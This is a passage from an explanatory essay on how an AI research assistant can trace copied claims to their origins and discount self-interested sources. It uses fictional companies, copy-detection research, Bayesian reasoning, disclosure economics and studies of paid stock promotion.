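Five of the seven reposts match one of Halden Ridge's press releases nearly word for word. The sixth, on a mining site, is a rewrite that appeared forty minutes later. It shares almost no sentences with the release, but it gives the same three figures in the same order and the same quotation from the chief executive. The seventh is in German, so you can't find it by matching words, but the figures and the order of the points are the same. The release gives the wrong year for the mine's closure, 1978 instead of 1987, and all seven reposts repeat the error.

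The wrong year is the strongest evidence of copying on the list. Two writers who each looked up the closure would probably both find the correct year, 1987, so agreement on that would mean little. They would be unlikely to make the same mistake independently.

When pages share text, the one with the earliest date is most likely the original. Dates can be misleading, though, because some sites display the date of the latest update, and a company may post a release on its own website a day after sending it out.

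An assistant should trace each claim separately, because a single page can contain claims from several parties. In the local newspaper's article, the lorry count came from the newspaper itself and the 91% figure came from Halden Ridge.

### How software detects copying

Finding near-identical text is largely a solved problem. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) ran a detector on 200,000 English-language news articles, published by 6,877 outlets between 2017 and 2019, and linked 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. News-agency stories outnumbered reproduced press releases by 52 to 8, so most of this copying was newspapers routinely printing Reuters or Associated Press reports. The proportions are presumably very different for a company like Halden Ridge, which no news agency covers. An agency story that ten papers print may well be independent of its subject, but it is still one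 source, and Wikipedia's editors count it as one.

Searching for matching text misses material that has been rewritten. *Rewrite the News* (2026) compared English-language stories from STA, the Slovenian news agency, with those of 15 foreign agencies in seven languages. About 52% of STA's stories shared content with the foreign ones, and the journalists had mostly merged and split sentences instead of copying them one for one. The reused passages tended to be in the middle and at the end of STA's stories, with new material at the top. An assistant that reads only the opening paragraphs of each result could therefore mistake a rewritten release for original reporting.

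The detector in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* doesn't show who copied whom, even when it matches sources correctly. If two sites each summarise a press release and a third copies one of the summaries, the detector puts all three in a single cluster. The assistant can then count them as one origin, but it still has to find the release to know whose claim it is.

Database researchers study a related problem in a field called truth discovery, which tries to work out the correct value when many sources disagree. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) compared the central idea to how teachers catch cheats in a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same right answers may both have studied, but if they give the same wrong answers, one probably copied from the other.

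Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) turned this into a calculation in *Data Fusion*. Suppose two sources are each right 80% of the time, and each question has one true answer and 100 equally likely false ones. If the sources are independent, they give the same true answer with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and the same false answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 100 = 0.0004. If one source instead copies 80% of its answers from the other and works out the rest by itself, the same formulas give the third column below.

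| The two sources give | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| The same false answer | 0.0004 | 0.16 | 400 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

A shared error is 400 times more probable if one source copied from the other, while a shared correct answer is only 1.2 times more probable. Each disagreement makes copying five times less likely. The method multiplies these ratios over all the questions that both sources answer, then combines the result with an initial guess about how common copying is.

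It then reduces each copier's vote to the fraction that is probably its own work. If the copying rate is again 80% and every pair of pages is certain to be linked, the first page counts as one vote, the second as 0.2, the third as 0.04, and so on. A Halden Ridge release and its seven reposts would together count as about 1.25 votes instead of eight.

Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple majority vote gave the right list of authors for 71% of them. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and also allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%. The most copied shops were often wrong. Caiman, which about 17 others seemed to copy, was right about 55% of the time, and a vote among the ten most copied shops was right for only 58%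 of the books.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) reports that the method can handle thousands of sources in seconds on one server, which is fast enough for wide use. But it was built for sources that cover many of the same questions, as bookshops do, and Halden Ridge's pages mostly make a single claim. The method also misses copying from a good source, because the copies share few errors, as *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes.

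A worse difficulty is that the program has to identify false answers before it can detect shared ones, and it identifies them partly by counting votes. Dong and colleagues knew that a heavily copied source could win the first round and make its copies look like honest agreement, so they allowed for copying from the start. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) argues that the reasoning is circular whenever most of the sources are dependent. Its method, designed for AI agents built on the same model, judges who depends on whom from known provenance or from how often the agents give the same answers, and never from the current estimate of the truth. Nineteen of Halden Ridge's twenty pages depend on one party, so an assistant should likewise establish who copied whom before it judges who is right.

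Language models can also group sources directly. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes a prompt that asks a model where each cited source's support "ultimately" comes from, called the *evidence root*. Reposts and articles based on the same press release share a root, and the model must report the number of distinct roots. This is very close to step 4, and unlike text matching, it could catch the rewritten article and the German one.

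The prompt treats different first-hand interviews as separate original sources. A model that followed it literally could count Halden Ridge's two interviews as independent confirmation of each other, even though the same man gave both. For a subject that writes most of its own record, the prompt should tell the model to identify who first made the claim.

### Step 5: who ought to have written and has not

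After four steps, the assistant has a list of who wrote about the subject. It then considers who would have written something if the claim were true. A commercial-scale nickel plant might treat 2,000 tonnes of waste a day. It would need an environmental permit, a large power connection, a buyer for the metal and about a hundred lorry-loads a day through the valley. Permits are usually public, a publicly listed buyer might well announce the contract, and residents complain about lorries. If there is no record of any of this, that counts against the claim.

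The same lack of records would not count against a modest claim. A demonstration plant that treats 20 tonnes a day may need only a minor permit, sells little metal and is unlikely to draw complaints, so it would leave few records. It also doesn't matter that no national newspaper has written about Halden Ridge. The assistant should count missing records against a claim only when the claim, if true, would have produced them.

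The assistant also has to allow for records it can't reach, such as a permit in a paper file or a complaint in a closed Facebook group. Failing to find a permit doesn't show that a company has none. Critics may also have kept quiet for their own reasons. The Wikipedia essay reports hardly any critical coverage of the Thunder Energies telescope in reliable sources, and suggests that the inventor's reputation for suing people who disagreed might explain this.

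### Step 6: searching for the missing voices

An assistant that searches only for the subject's name and product will mostly find the subject's own text, so it should also search for the words used by people missing from those results. A regulator files papers under the company's legal name and the site's address, a metallurgist uses the chemical name of the process, and people in the valley talk about the old mine and the lorries.

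The assistant found the twentieth page this way. The first nineteen came from searches for the company and its process. The local newspaper's headline mentioned neither, and its report turned up only when the assistant searched for the valley's name together with "mine waste". ChatGPT tends to do the opposite, aiming its single-site searches at vendors' own websites.

Search wording can also bias the results against a company. Adding "scam" or "fraud" to its name tends to bring up rivals, short sellers and websites that publish an "Is it a scam?" page about every name they can find. "Permit", "inspection", "customer" and "court" are better because they can turn up good news as well as bad.

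Sometimes the company running a search tool has its own interest in which results users see. For *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026) searched a large shopping site for headsets and sorted the results by price. Cables and other accessories filled the early pages, and headphones were not in the majority until page seven. Setting a price limit of $19 worked better, although the second result still cost $21. The paper also shows mathematically that rewording a query can recover useful results as long as the company has some interest in satisfying users. If the conflict is too strong, the site will return the company's preferred ranking whatever the user types, and the assistant has to search somewhere else.

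For Halden Ridge, the searches find no permit for a large plant and no buyer. The words "commercial scale" come from the company's website and press releases, and everybody else who used them was copying the company, taking its money or interviewing its chief executive. In the filing, where false statements carry penalties, the company describes a demonstration plant treating 20 tonnes a day, which fits the newspaper's count of one lorry-load a day. The sources that had split eighteen to two therefore trace back to two origins, the company and the newspaper. Both describe a small plant, though the company also advertises it as a large one. The 91% recovery figure comes only from the company, and nobody else has tested it.

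### What tracing can miss

The procedure depends on clues that a determined promoter can remove. Undisclosed payment is the hardest case, because an unpaid enthusiast could have written the same article. There may be hints, such as several outlets praising the same obscure company in the same week, or an outlet that sells guaranteed coverage on its advertising page. But the text alone cannot prove payment, which takes a bank record, a regulator's case or a confession. When the assistant finds no label, it should therefore record that it found no sign of payment, rather than that the source is independent.

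Invented reviewers leave more clues. A made-up metallurgist who praises Halden Ridge might have a portrait and a doctorate but no publications, no employer who lists them and no mention outside the sites that carry the praise. Wikipedia's essay on interviews describes a similar trick, in which public relations agents write a complete fake interview and post it on an open platform or in a paid section. The text can be flawless in both cases, so the assistant has to look elsewhere for evidence that the person exists. It should be careful about what it concludes from finding nothing, since plenty of real engineers and most real customers have no public profile.

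A rival that poses as neutral typically runs a comparison site or an industry association that always puts one product first or one company last. The legal notice often identifies the owner, as it did with Nickel Explained, but not if the owner is operating through another organisation. Wikipedia's page on independent sources gives the hypothetical example of a grassroots environmental group whose website calls it "100% independent" but whose money comes from unnamed corporations, which US funding law allows. The site's text can't establish who funds the group, and ownership records may not either.

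Hostile sources can depend on the subject in a way that copy detectors miss. Berti-Equille and colleagues give the example of a film reviewer who dislikes another reviewer's taste and contradicts every rating. The two look independent because they never agree, but one is only reacting to the other. A short seller who denies each of Halden Ridge's claims without having visited the plant or tested anything likewise adds no new evidence.

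Paid content that borrows an outlet's reputation is usually easier to detect, as long as the assistant opens the page. A paid article on a famous newspaper's website has a label above the headline or an outside contributor's byline. Some publications, including Forbes, have let contributors publish without an editor reviewing the article first, and public relations agents have used such programmes to promote their clients. The label usually disappears when another site copies the article or when the assistant sees only a search result with the newspaper's name on it. The newspaper's name matters because, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message even when nothing in the conversation confirms that source. An assistant that can't open the original page should name the site where it found the text rather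 than the newspaper.

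## How much weight self-written claims deserve

Halden Ridge's plant is small, despite what its press releases claim, but that doesn't settle whether the shares are worth buying. The user still needs to know whether the process would work in a full-size plant, and almost all the evidence on that comes from the company. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, gives a way to work out how much weight the company's claims deserve.

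The rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 0.20 is the same as odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. Then:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the evidence is a statement, an assistant has to estimate how likely the source would be to make it if the claim were true, and how likely if the claim were false. The second estimate depends more on the source's interests than the first.

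For example, Tarnwell calls its water-testing kit "award-winning". There are many awards, and mediocre products win some of them. If 60% of companies with a good kit would use the phrase, and 50% of companies with a poor one, the likelihood ratio is 1.2. An assistant that gave the kit a 50% chance of being good should then raise that to about 55%.

Suppose Tarnwell announces that it lost £2 million last year. Half of the companies with such a loss might publish it, but a profitable company has almost no reason to claim one. If one in a thousand would, the announcement is 500 times as likely when the loss is real, and a 0.30 probability that Tarnwell made the loss rises above 0.99. Tarnwell had the same interest in looking good when it made both statements, but they deserve different weight, so an assistant can't set one level of trust for everything the company writes.

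The ratio also depends on which claim the assistant is testing. "Award-winning" is fairly good evidence that Tarnwell has won an award, but poor evidence that the kit detects lead.

### One press release and eighteen pages

Suppose one in five processes like Halden Ridge's eventually works at full scale, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.20 that this one will. The company then reports a successful pilot run in a press release. The chance of such a release is 0.9 if the process works at full scale and still 0.6 if it doesn't, because a small plant can do well for a month on carefully chosen waste and the company decides what to call a success. The release is therefore 1.5 times as likely if the process works (0.9 ÷ 0.6), which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.375 and the probability from 0.20 to about 0.27.

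An engineer with no stake in the company would be less willing to call a poor run a success. If the engineer has only a 0.2 probability of doing so, the ratio is 4.5 and the belief rises to 0.53. The *discount*, the reduction in a claim's weight because of who made it and why, is the drop from 4.5 to 1.5. It comes entirely from the company's greater willingness to claim success if the process didn't work.

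Eighteen of the twenty pages the assistant found support the company. If it treats them as independent, it multiplies the odds by 1.5 eighteen times, a factor of about 1,478, and ends up more than 99% sure that the process works. But all eighteen have one origin, and once Halden Ridge had put out the release, the copies were almost bound to appear whether or not the process worked, so each copy has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Even if each of the seven reposts had a one in five chance of containing some independent work, the release and its reposts would count as about 1.25 votes under the earlier calculation for copied sources, and the assistant's belief that the process works would be 0.29.

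These probabilities are invented, so it is worth changing them to see which ones matter.

| Assumption | Ratio for the release | Belief after the release | Belief if all 18 pages count as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.997 |
| Starting belief of 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.07 | 0.99 |
| Starting belief of 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.999 |
| A failing process yields such a release with probability 0.8 | 1.125 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
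| A failing process yields such a release with probability 0.3 | 3 | 0.43 | above 0.999 |

The starting belief greatly affects the correct answer but barely changes the answer an assistant gets by miscounting the origins. In the fourth row, the release provides almost no evidence, yet an assistant that counted eighteen copies of it as separate sources would still conclude that the process probably works. Carefully estimating how far to trust each page helps little if the assistant has miscounted the origins.

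The annual filing also comes from the company, so it isn't independent evidence either. The assistant has to estimate how likely Halden Ridge was to include the run in the filing, given that it had already announced it. Directors face penalties for false statements in the filing, and lawyers tend to remove results that nobody can document. Suppose the chance that the filing omits the run is 0.2 if the process works and 0.7 if it doesn't. An omission would have a likelihood ratio of 0.29 and would reduce the assistant's belief that the process works from 0.27 to about 0.10.

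Halden Ridge's filing does include the run. On the same assumptions, the chances of that are 0.8 and 0.3, so the ratio is 2.7 and the belief rises to 0.50. The 0.3 is the least certain number, since a small plant can have a month of genuinely good results even if the process later fails at a hundred times the size. If it is 0.6, the belief rises only to 0.33. Either way, the filing adds more than the other seventeen promotional pages combined.

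### True statements chosen by a seller

Companies can also mislead with filtered evidence, by saying only true things and leaving out the unfavourable ones. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes a "clever arguer", a salesman whose job is to convince you that a closed box has a diamond inside. He can't lie, but he can leave things out. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. If you just add up the true signs he mentions, he can make you believe almost anything, as long as he has enough signs to choose from.

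Yudkowsky treats the arguer's decision to mention the stamp as the evidence, rather than the stamp alone. He illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host hides money behind one of three doors. You pick door 1, and the host opens door 2 to show an empty room. Whether you should switch to door 3 depends on the host's rule for opening doors, even though you see the same empty room in each case. If he always opens an empty room you didn't choose, you should switch. If he always opens door 2, switching makes no difference. If he opens a door only when your first choice was right, you should stay with door 1.

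A biased coin lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, and both are equally likely at the start. Somebody flips it ten times and truthfully tells you that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. Davis, in *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, works out what you should believe under two rules for reporting.

If the speaker would have reported those three flips however they landed, each head is twice as probable with the heads-biased coin. Three heads then favour that coin by 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, so the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.89. But if the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, each of which favours the tails-biased coin by 2 to 1. The seven tails together favour it by 128 to 1, so all ten flips favour it by 128 to 8, or 16 to 1, and the probability that the coin favours heads is 0.06.

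A listener often doesn't know which rule the speaker used to choose what to report. Suppose the speaker is equally likely to have picked three of the ten flips at random or to have reported every head. The report then favours the heads-biased coin by only 1.05 to 1. Even a one in ten chance of the heads-only rule reduces the original 8 to 1 to about 4.5 to 1. So an assistant can give less weight to a company's reported successes without being sure that the company is hiding its failures.

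More data doesn't protect a listener who is wrong about how the speaker selects evidence. Davis imagines a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. Ten thousand flips will produce about a hundred tails, and a speaker who wants to persuade you that the coin favours tails can report only those. A company with ten thousand customers can find a hundred who will write it a glowing letter. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give a medical example, in which an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not.

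Choosing the best of many results has a similar effect on numbers. If results follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a hundred is about 2.5 above. A standard deviation measures how far results typically lie from their average. Suppose Halden Ridge's process recovers 80% of the nickel on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between runs. The best of ten runs would average about 88%, and the best of a hundred about 92.5%. With fifty runs, the company would have an even chance of getting at least one result of 91% or more. The advertised figure could be accurate and still be 11 points higher than a full-size plant would achieve.

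In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) describes a salesman who has more test results than a buyer has time to take in. The salesman reports the best ones, so a sensible buyer assumes that every other result is no better than the worst one reported. If Tarnwell quotes five reviews and the least enthusiastic gives four stars out of five, the assistant should assume that the unquoted reviews gave four stars or fewer. It can't infer much more without knowing how many unquoted reviews there are.

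### When a weak argument counts against the seller

If a seller shows you its best evidence and it is weak, you should sometimes become more doubtful. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022) tested this in *A Pragmatic Account of the Weak Evidence Effect* with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant who could see all five revealed one to a judge, and earned a reward if the judge decided that the sticks' average length was more than five inches. In another version, the contestant wanted the judge to decide that it was less.

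A six-inch stick is longer than the midpoint, so on its own it favours "long". But if it is the contestant's longest stick, the other four are six inches or shorter and the average is probably below five. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected the contestant to show the strongest evidence available. This was the only group in which weak evidence reliably moved beliefs away from the conclusion the contestant wanted, to an average of about 35 on a scale from 0 to 100.

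Where an argument stops matters too. In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky describes a listener whose belief rises with each point the clever arguer makes and drops sharply when the arguer stops, because the listener now knows no more points are coming. An assistant reads a finished web page, so it always knows where the arguer stopped. It is a poor sign if Halden Ridge devotes forty pages to its process and the best evidence in them is one month's run.

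Weak evidence counts against a company only if the company was trying to persuade and could have shown something stronger. Tarnwell's entry in a business directory may be four lines long just because the office manager had ten minutes to fill it in.

### What silence means

The economist Sanford Grossman took the argument to its extreme in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981). He considers a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are in the box and can't lie about the number, but he can be vague. If he says there are at least six, there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven" and got a better price. If he says nothing, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

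It follows that almost every seller will reveal everything. The seller with 100 apples announces it so that the buyer doesn't assume he has fewer. The seller with 99 then has the best box among the silent sellers, so he also gains by speaking up, and so on down to the seller with none. Milgrom proves a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data. In both papers, the buyer assumes the worst consistent with what the seller said, so the seller does best by disclosing everything.

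The result depends on strong assumptions, so an assistant can't treat every figure missing from a small company's claims as bad news. Tarnwell has published no results for well water containing iron, but that doesn't show that the kit fails on it. For the result to hold, the seller has to know the answer, revealing it has to cost nothing, and buyers have to be able to check it. Milgrom also assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, and suggests relaxing this assumption by letting the amount of data vary in a way the buyer can't verify.

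Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, set out to explain why managers withhold information that would affect their share price, such as forecasts of annual earnings. His explanation is that a manager may have no forecast to report, and investors can't distinguish that manager from one with a bad forecast. Investors therefore don't assume the worst when a manager says nothing, which lets managers with bad news withhold it.

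A simple calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose a kit's score in a proper test is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and there is a known probability that the maker has had it tested. A maker with a result publishes it only if the score is higher than buyers would assume if it published nothing. Buyers know this, so they assume that a kit without a published score would get the average score of all such kits.

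| Chance that the maker has a test result | Score that buyers should assume from silence |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 10% | 49 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 24 |
| 100% | 0 |

The last row is Grossman's empty box. A forty-person company that has probably never paid for a laboratory trial belongs near the top of the table, where a buyer can infer almost nothing from silence, while a large manufacturer with its own laboratory belongs near the bottom. So before an assistant treats a gap in Tarnwell's record as a warning, it should estimate how likely Tarnwell is to have the missing information. Halden Ridge certainly knows how many runs it has made, so it would be fair to count its silence about the others against it.

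People tend to judge self-written claims too generously. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had pairs of people play a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed good results and withheld bad ones, and predicted quite accurately how receivers would respond. Many receivers were not sceptical enough when senders withheld a result, unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. A person who buys one water-testing kit in a lifetime gets no such feedback.

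Generosity also affects what companies choose to publish. *The Dog that Did Not Bark* examines companies that give no guidance on their future earnings. In its model, companies face less pressure to disclose, and reveal less, when share prices don't fully reflect what silence implies. Assistants could have the same effect on product information if they treat an unpublished test as neutral, because a company would then lose nothing by withholding a bad result.

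### A speaker who cares partly about the listener

Companies and promoters differ in how much they care what happens to the people they persuade. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, put this into a formula. If the listener takes some action, the listener receives a reward R<sub>L</sub> and the speaker receives R<sub>S</sub>. The speaker acts as if the value of the action were

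λ × R<sub>L</sub> + (1 − λ) × R<sub>S</sub>

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener, and one with λ = 0 cares only about themselves. The speaker usually says whatever leads to the highest value, with some randomness. The listener knows this and works backwards from the advice to the likely quality of the product.

A buyer must choose between two kits, A and B, and thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. The better kit is worth 1 to the buyer and the other is worth 0. An adviser earns a commission worth 1 if the buyer chooses A and nothing if the buyer chooses B. The adviser gives weight λ to the buyer's payoff and 1 − λ to its own commission. If A is better, the adviser gains λ + (1 − λ) = 1 by recommending A instead of B. If B is better, the adviser gains (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ by recommending A, which is negative when λ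 is above one-half.

The adviser then recommends A with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−10d</sup>), where d is the gain. The 10, which Oktar and colleagues used in their simulations, sets how reliably the adviser picks the more valuable option.

| λ | Recommends A if A is better | Recommends A if B is better | Likelihood ratio | Buyer's belief that A is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
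| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 8.4 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.002 | about 400 | above 0.99 |

An adviser with λ = 0 recommends A whatever its quality, so the buyer learns nothing from the recommendation. Without the commission, even a rather selfish adviser is useful. At λ = 0.2 the ratio is 7.4, because the adviser gains nothing by misleading the buyer and cares a little about helping them choose well.

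People seem to reason in roughly this way. In *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), the same researchers asked 626 Americans to judge recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. The person recommending the card was a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and stood to earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller when the recommender was close to them. The model's average predictions correlated closely with the participants' average answers (0.94 to 0.99).

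However, a much simpler rule, subtracting the size of the speaker's reward from the speaker's benevolence, did about as well. It explained 31.9% of the variation in people's answers, against 31.7% for the full model. In a second experiment with 555 people, the speaker and the listener gained together, for example by splitting the credit card bonus equally. Larger bonuses now made people trust the advice more, as the full model predicted, while the simple rule predicted the opposite.

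An assistant therefore has to consider how a source is paid as well as how much. The newsletter that Halden Ridge paid $30,000 keeps the fee even if its readers lose everything. A chief executive who has to hold his shares for ten years loses money along with the other shareholders if the process fails, which is some reason to take him more seriously. The same is true of an engineering firm that Halden Ridge pays only if the plant meets its target. But if the chief executive can sell his shares next month, he may profit from sounding optimistic today.

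The model covers motives but leaves out competence, as Wu and colleagues point out when they use it to evaluate language models. Tarnwell's founder might have a λ close to 1 and still be wrong about the kit.

### Which claims need the largest discount

An assistant can sort the claims on a company's website by how easily the company could make them if they were false, and apply a rough discount to each type. It can't estimate two probabilities from scratch for every sentence.

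| Type of claim | Example | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable fact | The kit costs £35 | Very small |
| Claim against interest | Tarnwell lost £2 million last year | Very small |
| Claim that is costly if false | Halden Ridge's filing reports a 30-day run | Moderate |
| Forecast | A full-size plant will open in 2029 | Large |
| Comparison | The most accurate kit on the market | Large |
| Praise | Award-winning, trusted, innovative | Nearly total |

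A fact is checkable in this sense if outsiders can easily verify it and probably would. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anybody with scales can confirm, with a doctor's boast of being "the best ulcer doctor in the world", which nobody can test because it isn't clear what "best" means. A buyer would notice within minutes if Tarnwell charged £50 instead of £35. The 99% accuracy figure looks as precise as the price, but checking it takes a laboratory and contaminated water. It deserves less weight than the price until Tarnwell publishes its test method or somebody else repeats the test.

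Claims against interest need some care, because whether an admission hurts the subject depends on who reads it. A charity that describes a severe shortage of money may be hoping for donations. A company that admits to a harmless fault, such as being "too focused on quality", is promoting itself. Tarnwell's admission that it lost £2 million is convincing because the loss is large, specific and unwelcome to both customers and investors. But the admission gives the assistant no reason to trust Tarnwell's claim in the next paragraph that it will be profitable by spring.

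A false statement can cost a company money because the law punishes lies, as with a filing, or because the company has promised to pay if the statement is wrong. Grossman's paper shows how a warranty can stand in for information that is hard to put into words. Few buyers can judge how well a manufacturer built a car, but all of them can tell when it breaks down, so a maker of bad cars would lose money by guaranteeing them. If Tarnwell offered to refund any customer whose laboratory result disagreed with the kit, that would be better evidence of accuracy than any praise it wrote about the kit. But a guarantee deters false claims only if customers actually use it and the company expects to be around to pay, which a firm close to bankruptcy may not.

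Forecasts need a large discount because nobody can prove them wrong until later, and optimists make them in good faith. An assistant can often judge a forecast better by checking the company's old press releases for its earlier predictions. If Halden Ridge said in 2022 that it would open a full-size plant in 2024, and in 2024 that it would open one in 2026, the new date of 2029 deserves little weight. A forecast from a company that met its last four targets deserves more.

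When a company compares its product with others, it picks the rivals, the measure and the conditions. Tarnwell may have compared its kit with four others and left out the two that beat it, or tested them all at the lead concentration where its kit does best. An assistant can sometimes take a narrower, more useful claim from the comparison. If Tarnwell publishes the five kits' readings on the same ten water samples, the assistant can use the readings and ignore the ranking.

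A company's praise of itself is almost no evidence of quality, because good and bad companies use the same words. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1. A website full of praise shouldn't make an assistant think worse of Tarnwell, since honest companies write such websites too.

### Whether interested arguments are worth anything

One might object that all this is too generous, and that an assistant should ignore a seller who will say whatever brings in a sale. The first row of the λ table supports this objection for bare recommendations, and an assistant should learn almost nothing from being told that Halden Ridge is a great investment.

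But an argument can give sound reasons no matter who makes it. If Halden Ridge publishes the chemistry, the temperatures and the readings from every day of the run, a metallurgist can check whether they make sense. The company's motive for publishing them has no effect on the chemistry. Yudkowsky warns against using the filter as an excuse to dismiss any argument you dislike, since a blue stamp on the box is evidence even when a salesman points it out.

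He also distinguishes between people who know a dispute well and people who are new to it. Someone who already knows the best arguments for their own side can't assume that a hostile argument leaves out other good ones in their favour, so they have to deal with the facts it contains. Someone new to a subject who has heard only one side has good reason to be wary of what is missing. A user who asks an assistant about an obscure company is nearly always in the second position.

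Courts deal with the problem by hearing two biased sides, on the theory that somebody has a motive to present each piece of evidence. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as one curious investigator when there are only two possible answers. Tarnwell rarely has an opponent, because nobody is paid to point out the thirty refunds. An assistant that wants the opposing evidence has to look for it.

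### Whether the calculation is too hard

A more technical objection is that nobody can do these calculations. To interpret a statement exactly, a listener would have to consider every rule the speaker might be following and what each rule would produce in every possible state of the world. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical foundations of AI alignment, has argued that interpreting a statement this way can be extremely hard to compute, even when the speaker's rule is simple enough for the listener to predict the next statement.

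The objection holds for exact calculation, and it is a good reason to distrust any assistant that states a belief as precisely as 27.3%. It matters less for rough estimates. The simple subtraction rule matched people's judgments about as well as the full model when the speaker's gains were unrelated to the listener's, as is usual in advertising. An assistant that also checks for shared gains would avoid the rule's error in the second experiment.

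Most companies publish what makes them look good, and it helps that this rule is obvious. Davis remarks that "blatant cherry-picking is the best kind", because a listener who can see how the facts were selected can correct for it. Halden Ridge's own website is therefore less dangerous than Nickel Explained, the educational-looking site it secretly runs. A reader who takes Nickel Explained for a neutral guide will treat its selected facts as a fair sample and make the same mistake as the listener who arrived at 8 to 1.

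A bias that many honest writers share is harder to detect. Davis points out that if one speaker is selective, comparing her reports with everyone else's will show it. But comparison won't help if everyone in a field has the same reasons to leave things out, because their reports will agree. For instance, mining trade journals may all depend on mining companies for advertising, even if none of them has taken money from Halden Ridge. An assistant can't calculate the effect precisely, but it can avoid treating those journals as independent sources when they agree.

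A more precise estimate often wouldn't change the decision. With a starting belief of 0.20, any ratio from 1 to 3 for Halden Ridge's press release gives a belief between 0.20 and 0.43. Somebody who would buy the shares only if the process were more likely than not to work wouldn't buy anywhere in that range. For the filing, reasonable estimates give a belief between 0.33 and 0.50, which reaches that buyer's threshold. Better estimates of the same two documents won't narrow that range much, but an independent test of the process would.

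## Checking small listed companies

An assistant can find out more about Halden Ridge than about Tarnwell, because a company that sells shares to the public usually has to publish accounts and report its directors' share dealings. It is much less likely to find an analyst who follows the company and has no stake in it.

IR Magazine, a trade publication for companies' investor-relations staff, gave these figures for the number of analysts who cover listed companies:

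| Total value of the company's shares | No analyst | One to three | Four or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than $250 million | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| $250 million to $1 billion | 17% | 27% | 56% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 4% | 11% | 85% |
| $10 billion to $100 billion | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The article is undated but describes MiFID II, an overhaul of EU securities rules that took effect in January 2018, as recent, so the figures are probably from 2018 or 2019. They came from Litchfield Hills Research, which sells research to the companies it covers and benefits if small companies feel neglected. According to the accompanying text, only 5% of the smallest companies have any coverage, but the table implies 15%. The 5% may be the share with at least four analysts. Coverage has probably not improved since the article appeared. The European Commission reports in the memorandum to *Delegated Regulation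 (EU) 2026/1092* (2026) that research on EU companies is scarce and still declining, though it gives no comparable percentages.

Banks mostly send their research reports to paying clients through terminals such as Bloomberg's, while research that a company has paid for is often free to read. An assistant that searches the open web will therefore tend to find the reports that companies paid for and miss the banks'. Litchfield's chief executive, Theodore O'Neill, told small companies that investors can't find them without published earnings estimates, and that it doesn't matter whether these come from "investment banks, company-sponsored research or Jack's Research Shack". He may be right about getting noticed, but the source of an estimate matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to believe it.

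### Articles with a hidden sponsor

In a *pump-and-dump*, promoters spread good news about a share they own and sell when the price rises. Researchers rarely know for certain which articles belong to such a scheme. Their best sample came from Rick Pearson, who wrote regularly for Seeking Alpha, a website where independent contributors publish articles about shares. A public relations firm offered him money to promote particular shares without disclosing the payment. He went undercover instead, collected more than a hundred paid articles by other writers and took them to the SEC.

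*Fake News* (Kogan, Moskowitz and Niessner, 2019) combined Pearson's articles with others that the SEC had identified, for a total of 171 articles by 20 writers about 47 companies. One article, from September 2013, promoted Biozone's drug-delivery technology and predicted that it would capture a large share of several drug markets. According to a later SEC lawsuit, Biozone had given up trying to develop an injectable drug with the technology more than a year before the article appeared.

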